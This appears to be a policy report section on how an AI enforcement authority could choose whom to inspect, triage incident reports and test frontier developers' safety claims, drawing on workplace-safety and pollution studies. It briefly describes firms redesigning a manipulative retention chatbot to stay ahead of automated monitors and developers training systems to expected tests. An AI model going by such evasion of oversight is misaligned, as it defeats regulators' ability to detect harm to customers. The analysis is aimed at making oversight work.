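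Insurers can inspect companies too, because they lose money when a client causes damage. They can charge careless clients more, refuse to cover them, or make safety measures a condition of the policy. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the inspections outweigh this effect, and finds insurance most promising against catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. Insurers add less for small risks and for harm to customers, because a company with a dangerous product already expects to lose sales.

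Standard insurance policies typically exclude the catastrophes where Trout thinks insurers could help most. Trout would therefore require the leading AI developers to buy cover for them, ideally from one specialised insurer that the developers own together, and would bar developers from insuring themselves. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund the research. Trout also discusses critics of regulation by insurance, who point to insurers that underpriced cover to win customers and rewarded paperwork instead of safety.

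Even a good insurer would leave gaps. It pays only up to the policy limit, so if that limit is $1 billion, it has little reason to care whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $100 billion. It normally won't cover a client's deliberate crimes, and it has no reason to pursue a company that overcharges a million strangers by $2 each. If insurers and lawsuits came to provide much of the pressure on companies to prevent ordinary accidents, a regulator could move some of its accident staff to nuisances that nobody sues over and to disasters too large for anyone to insure.

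## How should an enforcer choose whom and what to inspect?

Once an authority has decided roughly how much staff time each kind of harm gets, it still has to choose which companies to inspect. A country may have five frontier developers. The authority can visit all of them every year, so it only has to choose which of their claims and models to test. The same country may have 20,000 firms that use AI to screen applicants, set prices or answer patients. If the authority can make 200 full visits a year, it reaches 1% of these firms, and the good those visits do depends heavily on how it chooses the 200.

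### Picking 200 firms out of 20,000

An authority can rank firms by a risk score, pick them at random, follow up complaints, or start from the incident reports that firms file about themselves.

| Method | What it misses | How a firm can game it |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk score** | New kinds of harm, and firms that record little | Under-report errors, or describe a tool so that it falls into a low-risk class |
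| **Random draw** | Most of the worst firms, because they are rare | Hardly at all, though it can gamble on the low odds |
| **Complaints** | Harm that victims can't see or can't trace to AI | Hide the complaint form, pay victims to keep quiet, or flood the authority with complaints about a rival |
| **Incident reports** | Whatever the firm failed to notice | Write vaguely, or decide that an event falls outside the definition |

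Choosing inspection targets by risk score can penalize companies for honest reporting. OSHA, the US federal workplace safety agency, used injury rates to choose its targets. According to a critique published by the Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank, inspectors often visited firms that complied fully but had high injury rates, and missed dangerous firms that reported low rates. A risk score for companies that use AI could easily repeat this mistake, because a company that logs every error its hiring tool makes will look worse than one that keeps no log.

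Random visits find fewer violations than well-targeted ones, but they show whether the other ways of choosing firms work. Suppose inspectors find serious violations at 12% of firms with high risk scores and at 11% of firms chosen at random. The score is nearly worthless, but without the random visits the authority wouldn't learn this, because it would only see violations at firms it already suspected.

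### What workplace inspections achieve

The best evidence on whether inspections change anything comes from workplace safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that they had not. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the researchers found no harm to jobs or sales. They didn't know the full pool from which inspectors had picked workplaces, so they chose the comparison group by matching on industry, region and other traits. Reviewers at the US Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence "moderate".

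A larger study used a true lottery. Each year OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates in a survey of hazardous industries. When a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones to inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the lists from 2001 to 2010 and estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

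Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported this research, was more cautious and called the finding "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence" in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. It reported that the test the researchers had specified in advance showed only 3% fewer serious injuries at workplaces chosen for a visit, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The 3% is diluted because about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never visited, and about a quarter of those not chosen were visited within three years.

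Inspections look like good value on either estimate of the injuries they prevent. Arnold Ventures estimates that an inspection costs OSHA about $3,400 and prevents 0.8 injuries. In an online appendix, Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs employers, workers and the rest of society about $53,500. An inspection therefore saves roughly $43,000 on the cautious estimate and $128,000 on the higher one. Neither figure subtracts what firms spent on repairs.

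In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. They found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of visits by choosing workplaces this way. Suppose 20 injuries are expected at one factory and a visit would prevent one of them, while 12 are expected at another and a visit would prevent three. An inspector working from a list of the worst records would go to the first factory, even though visiting the second would prevent more injuries. Past records also go out of date. OSHA's lists used injury rates from two years earlier, and the researchers point out that the most dangerous workplaces may have changed since then.

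Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries worked nearly as well as inspecting those where a visit was predicted to help most. This is encouraging for a new inspectorate, because it can estimate how much harm a firm will cause long before it has made enough visits to estimate how much a visit will help.

But AI inspectors lack the data for either. American law required these employers to log every work-related injury, and OSHA checked a random sample of their survey answers against the logs and imposed large fines for false answers. Few companies have to keep a comparable log of their AI systems' wrong decisions. If an authority buys a risk model before it can require such a log, it will be training the model on news stories and complaints.

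### Officials' judgement against the lottery

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, allowed the researchers to run. They doubled the rate of inspection at one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more than before.

The extra visits mostly went to the wrong plants. When officials chose where to go, they visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In an earlier version of the paper (2014), they also estimated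 that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost plants about half as much as a normal one, since regulators in Gujarat kept most of their costly penalties for extreme cases.

Gujarat's officials could act on whatever they had seen or heard about a plant, while OSHA's list followed a fixed formula with old data. This difference helps explain why the officials' choices did so well and OSHA's list did so poorly. Even so, Duflo and colleagues call the Gujarat regulator's information on pollution poor and expect better monitoring to reduce emissions. Both studies suggest that an inspectorate should spend money on finding out who is causing harm before paying for more visits.

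Officials at a new AI inspectorate won't have years of experience with visits, so their hunches deserve less trust than those of Gujarat's officials. They could start by choosing perhaps a third of their visits at random and reduce that share as they learn which signs predict trouble. They should write down their reasons for choosing the rest. Written reasons guard against favouritism, and in the United States an inspector who needs a warrant may have to show a judge that they used neutral criteria to choose whom to inspect.

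### Why firms obey when inspectors rarely come

Many firms obey rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988. In Harrington's model, the regulator rarely inspects firms in good standing. A firm that fails an inspection goes on a watch list, where inspections are frequent, and it can leave the list only by passing one.

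Suppose that obeying a rule costs a firm $100,000 a year and the fine for breaking it is $150,000. A firm in good standing has a 10% chance of an inspection each year, so if it breaks the rule it expects to pay $15,000 a year in fines. A firm on the watch list has a 50% chance, which raises the expected fine to $75,000. Both amounts are less than the $100,000 cost of obeying, so a firm that looked only one year ahead would never comply.

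A firm that looks further ahead will comply while it is on the watch list, which lasts two years on average, and then break the rule until it next fails an inspection, about ten years later. Over those 12 years, it pays $15,000 a year for the ten years it breaks the rule and $100,000 a year for the two years it complies, an average of about $29,000 a year. If it always broke the rule, it would end up on the watch list permanently and pay an average of $75,000 a year. The firm therefore complies one year in six, and inspectors visit it about once every six years. If the regulator spread the same number of visits evenly, the expected fine would be $25,000 a year, and the firm would never comply.

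The regulator can get more compliance by making the list harder to leave. If passing an inspection got the firm off the list only one time in four, the firm would comply for eight of every 18 years. But inspectors would have to visit it more often, because it would spend longer on the list.

The OSHA data allow a rough test of whether the threat of an inspection alone changes behaviour. Workplaces just above the cutoff for OSHA's list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Among workplaces that were not inspected, Johnson and colleagues found no difference in later injuries between the two sides of the cutoff. They also found no sign that firms had lowered their reported injuries to stay under the cutoff, which changed from year to year and was hard to predict.

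This result doesn't refute Harrington, because OSHA didn't tell firms they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and firms can't respond to a threat they don't know about. An AI authority with a watch list should therefore tell firms when they are on it and what they must do to get off it, but keep the exact scoring formula secret so that firms can't aim just below the cutoff.

### When more monitoring only makes more work

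Software could watch far more firms than inspectors can visit. It could test thousands of chatbots every night and flag those that mislead customers. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) use game theory to show how this can fail. In their model, a firm caught using a harmful practice can redesign it slightly, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. The firm may comply from the start, stop once caught, or keep redesigning forever.

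The same logic applies to an invented subscription app that earns $50,000 a month from a chatbot that talks people out of cancelling. Each time the regulator catches it, the company pays a $60,000 fine and can write a new version for $80,000. If the regulator takes six months to catch each version, the company earns $300,000 from it and pays $140,000, so it carries on. If better software cuts the delay to three months, the company still makes $10,000 on each version, so customers suffer as much as before and the regulator has twice as many cases. The company loses money on a new version, and gives up, only when the delay falls below about 2.8 months.

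Jin and colleagues call this a threshold. Below it, more monitoring can add to the workload without reducing total harm. The threshold rises if the firm uses AI to redesign the trick more cheaply. If a new version costs $10,000 instead of $80,000, the regulator in the example has to catch it within six weeks. A higher fine would also help, where the law allows one.

People still have to check what the software flags. Suppose it scans 100,000 chatbots, of which 1,000 break the rules. If it catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces 5,850 flags, of which only 15% are correct. Staff who can review 1,000 flags will find about 154 real violations. Raising the detection rate to 99% would increase that to about 167, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would increase it to about 645. An authority short of reviewers should therefore ask a software supplier about false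 alarms first.

Nobody has yet tested this theoretical result on an AI regulator, but it suggests that partly funding an automated monitoring system could be worse than concentrating on fewer practices and catching each new version quickly.

### Whose reports get read

An authority's choices can also change what people tell it later. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a supervisor that receives about 25 reports a month from ordinary users, 12 from organised testing events and five from experts, and can handle only half of the work. They compared four policies: first come, first served; random choice; highest priority first; and a mix that balances priority with variety.

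The reports that the supervisor handled had an average potential damage of 559 units under the priority policy, 458 under the mixed policy, 205 under random choice and 181 under first come, first served. The reports handled under the priority policy were therefore about three times as serious as those handled in order of arrival.

Cebrian and colleagues assumed that a group sends more reports if the supervisor acts on them and fewer if it doesn't. Under this assumption, priority-driven policies had the drawback of giving experts more reason to report and ordinary users less. Security problems became rarer, but problems with content moderation and everyday use came back. After a few years, a supervisor judging by the reports it received might conclude that ordinary users had few complaints.

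Much of this follows from the assumptions. The simulation assigned more potential damage to expert reports and let experts report security problems but never privacy violations. The researchers also ran their policies on about 152,000 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic language, but they measured "damage" by how toxic the words were, so a polite conversation that helps a fraudster would count as causing little damage. The priority score also uses a logarithm, so for an easily encountered fault, 100 times the damage roughly doubles the score. An authority that wanted to minimise expected harm would give disasters much more weight than that.

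Still, the feedback is plausible, and it would affect nuisance cases most because ordinary users are the ones who notice them. An authority could assign one reviewer to read a random sample of low-ranked reports and tell the senders what happened. A short reply takes little time and gives people a reason to report again.

### What an incident report should contain

Officials can sort incident reports only if the reports contain the right facts. Under California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer must give little more than the reasons an incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Reports under the EU code of practice cover much more. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role,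 the corrective steps and a root cause analysis, with updates every four weeks until the company resolves the problem.

A company that must explain the root cause of an incident before it can file a report will file late. The first report could therefore be short, covering five questions that staff can answer in an hour: what happened, how many people it affected, whether it is still happening, whether anyone can undo it, and when the company's systems will delete the records. The last question matters because state laws make developers report incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep, as *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) explains.

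Companies also need to know which events they must report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022 but still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Reporting systems in these industries usually aim either to learn from mistakes or to hold companies responsible. They rarely manage both, because people won't volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that an authority with both aims may need separate systems. American aviation has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers.

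More channels also make it harder for one company to control the account of what happened. If an AI agent in a hospital gives a wrong dose, the developer has the model's logs, the hospital knows what the nurse did, and the patient's family may be the first to notice that something is wrong.

### Sorting three reports

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's frontier AI law, lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. One workable method is to assess each report on four factors. *Severity* is how badly the worst-affected person suffers, and *spread* is how many people the harm has reached or could soon reach. Together they give the size of the harm, which should decide how much work a case gets. *Reversibility* is whether someone can still undo the harm, and *evidence at risk* is whether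 the evidence will soon disappear. These two should decide how quickly the enforcer acts.

Adding the four answers into one score would hide this difference, since a small case may need a phone call today while a large one may safely wait a month.

Suppose an enforcer receives three reports on a Monday morning. In the first, drivers complain that a parking app's AI assistant has added a $3 fee to about 200,000 bills without asking. In the second, a clinic reports that its AI scheduling agent cancelled 140 follow-up appointments over the weekend, some of them for cancer patients. In the third, a manufacturer says that an hour ago a caller using an AI clone of its finance director's voice persuaded a clerk to transfer $400,000.

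| | Parking app (nuisance) | Clinic's agent (accidental) | Cloned voice (intentional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | $3 per driver | A missed check could cost a life | $400,000 for one firm |
| **Spread** | 200,000 drivers, $600,000 in all | 140 patients, but 300 other clinics use the same agent | One firm so far |
| **Reversibility** | The company can refund everyone at any time | Good if the clinic rebooks this week | Good for a few hours, then poor |
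| **Evidence at risk** | Little, as billing records last for years | The supplier deletes logs after 14 days and replaces the model on Friday | The voice company may delete a closed account |
| **First step** | A letter this month | An engineer today | A call to the bank and police now |

The official on duty can take the first steps without deciding which case matters most. The official should start by calling the bank and the police about the stolen money, because those calls take ten minutes and the money may be gone by lunch. The official should then send two short orders to preserve evidence, one to the supplier of the clinic's agent and one to the company whose software cloned the voice. If the authority can't issue such orders, it can ask both to preserve the evidence voluntarily.

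The authority then assigns the most staff to the clinic. The clinic can rebook its own patients, but probably only the authority will ask the other 300 clinics whether their appointments have vanished too. An engineer should copy the current model's settings before Friday, because the fault may be impossible to reproduce without them.

The police take over the search for the caller. The authority can check later whether the voice company makes sure its customers have permission to clone a voice. If three more firms report similar calls that week, this case should get higher priority.

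The parking app can wait, but the authority shouldn't drop it, since drivers have lost more in total than the manufacturer has. The authority could write to the app's company, demand refunds within 30 days and open a full investigation only if the company refuses. To catch cases like this, the authority needs software or a clerk to group complaints by company before anyone ranks them.

First reports are often wrong, so staff should sort them again after a few days. Two officials should also rate some of the same reports independently. The experts who rated incidents for MIT's tracker often disagreed on severity, and an authority's staff may do no better.

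### Choosing what to test at a frontier developer

Much of the evidence on targeting applies only where there are many similar firms. OSHA's lotteries covered more than 13,000 workplaces, which was enough for an algorithm to learn where visits helped. Nobody can train such an algorithm on five developers, each with different models and safeguards. The finding that officials choose better than a lottery also matters less if inspectors visit everyone. Harrington's watch list saves effort by moving visits from good firms to bad ones, but a regulator with a permanent team at every developer has few visits to move. The model of Jin and colleagues still applies because it needs only one regulator and one firm. A developer is redesigning in their sense if it blocks the exact trick an inspector used but leaves the underlying weakness in place.

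An inspector at a frontier developer has to choose which claims to test. Suppose a company's safety reports contain 40 claims that an outsider could test, and the inspector has time for eight a year. If the inspector picks all eight at random and five of the 40 claims are false, there is a 69% chance of testing at least one false claim. If only one is false, the chance is 20%. Random testing is therefore a good way to catch a company that is careless throughout, but it would usually miss a single important error.

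A better plan is to choose about five of the eight by judgement and draw the other three by lot. The team should begin with claims that the company's whole argument depends on, such as a claim that a model can't help someone make a pathogen, and with anything that has changed since the last check. Drawing lots keeps the company from guessing which of its claims won't be checked. The team can also draw lots to choose which days' logs to read and which unreleased models to examine.

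Examiners who work at a developer every day can notice changes that a formula would miss. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a standing team of examiners at each developer. In its hypothetical example, the team notices that an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks now takes two. There may be a good reason, such as faster software, but the examiners would know to ask about it.

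Public test scores are a weaker guide. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers, an evaluator that writes tests, investors, the media and a regulator. The regulator could see test scores, incidents and news, but not the models' true capabilities. When the evaluator kept test questions and scoring weights private, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction shrank on most tests but grew on a few. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions, and they varied the tests rather than the regulator's inspections.

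Developers have a reason to train their systems for any test they expect, so inspectors should keep some tests secret and replace them once a developer has seen them.
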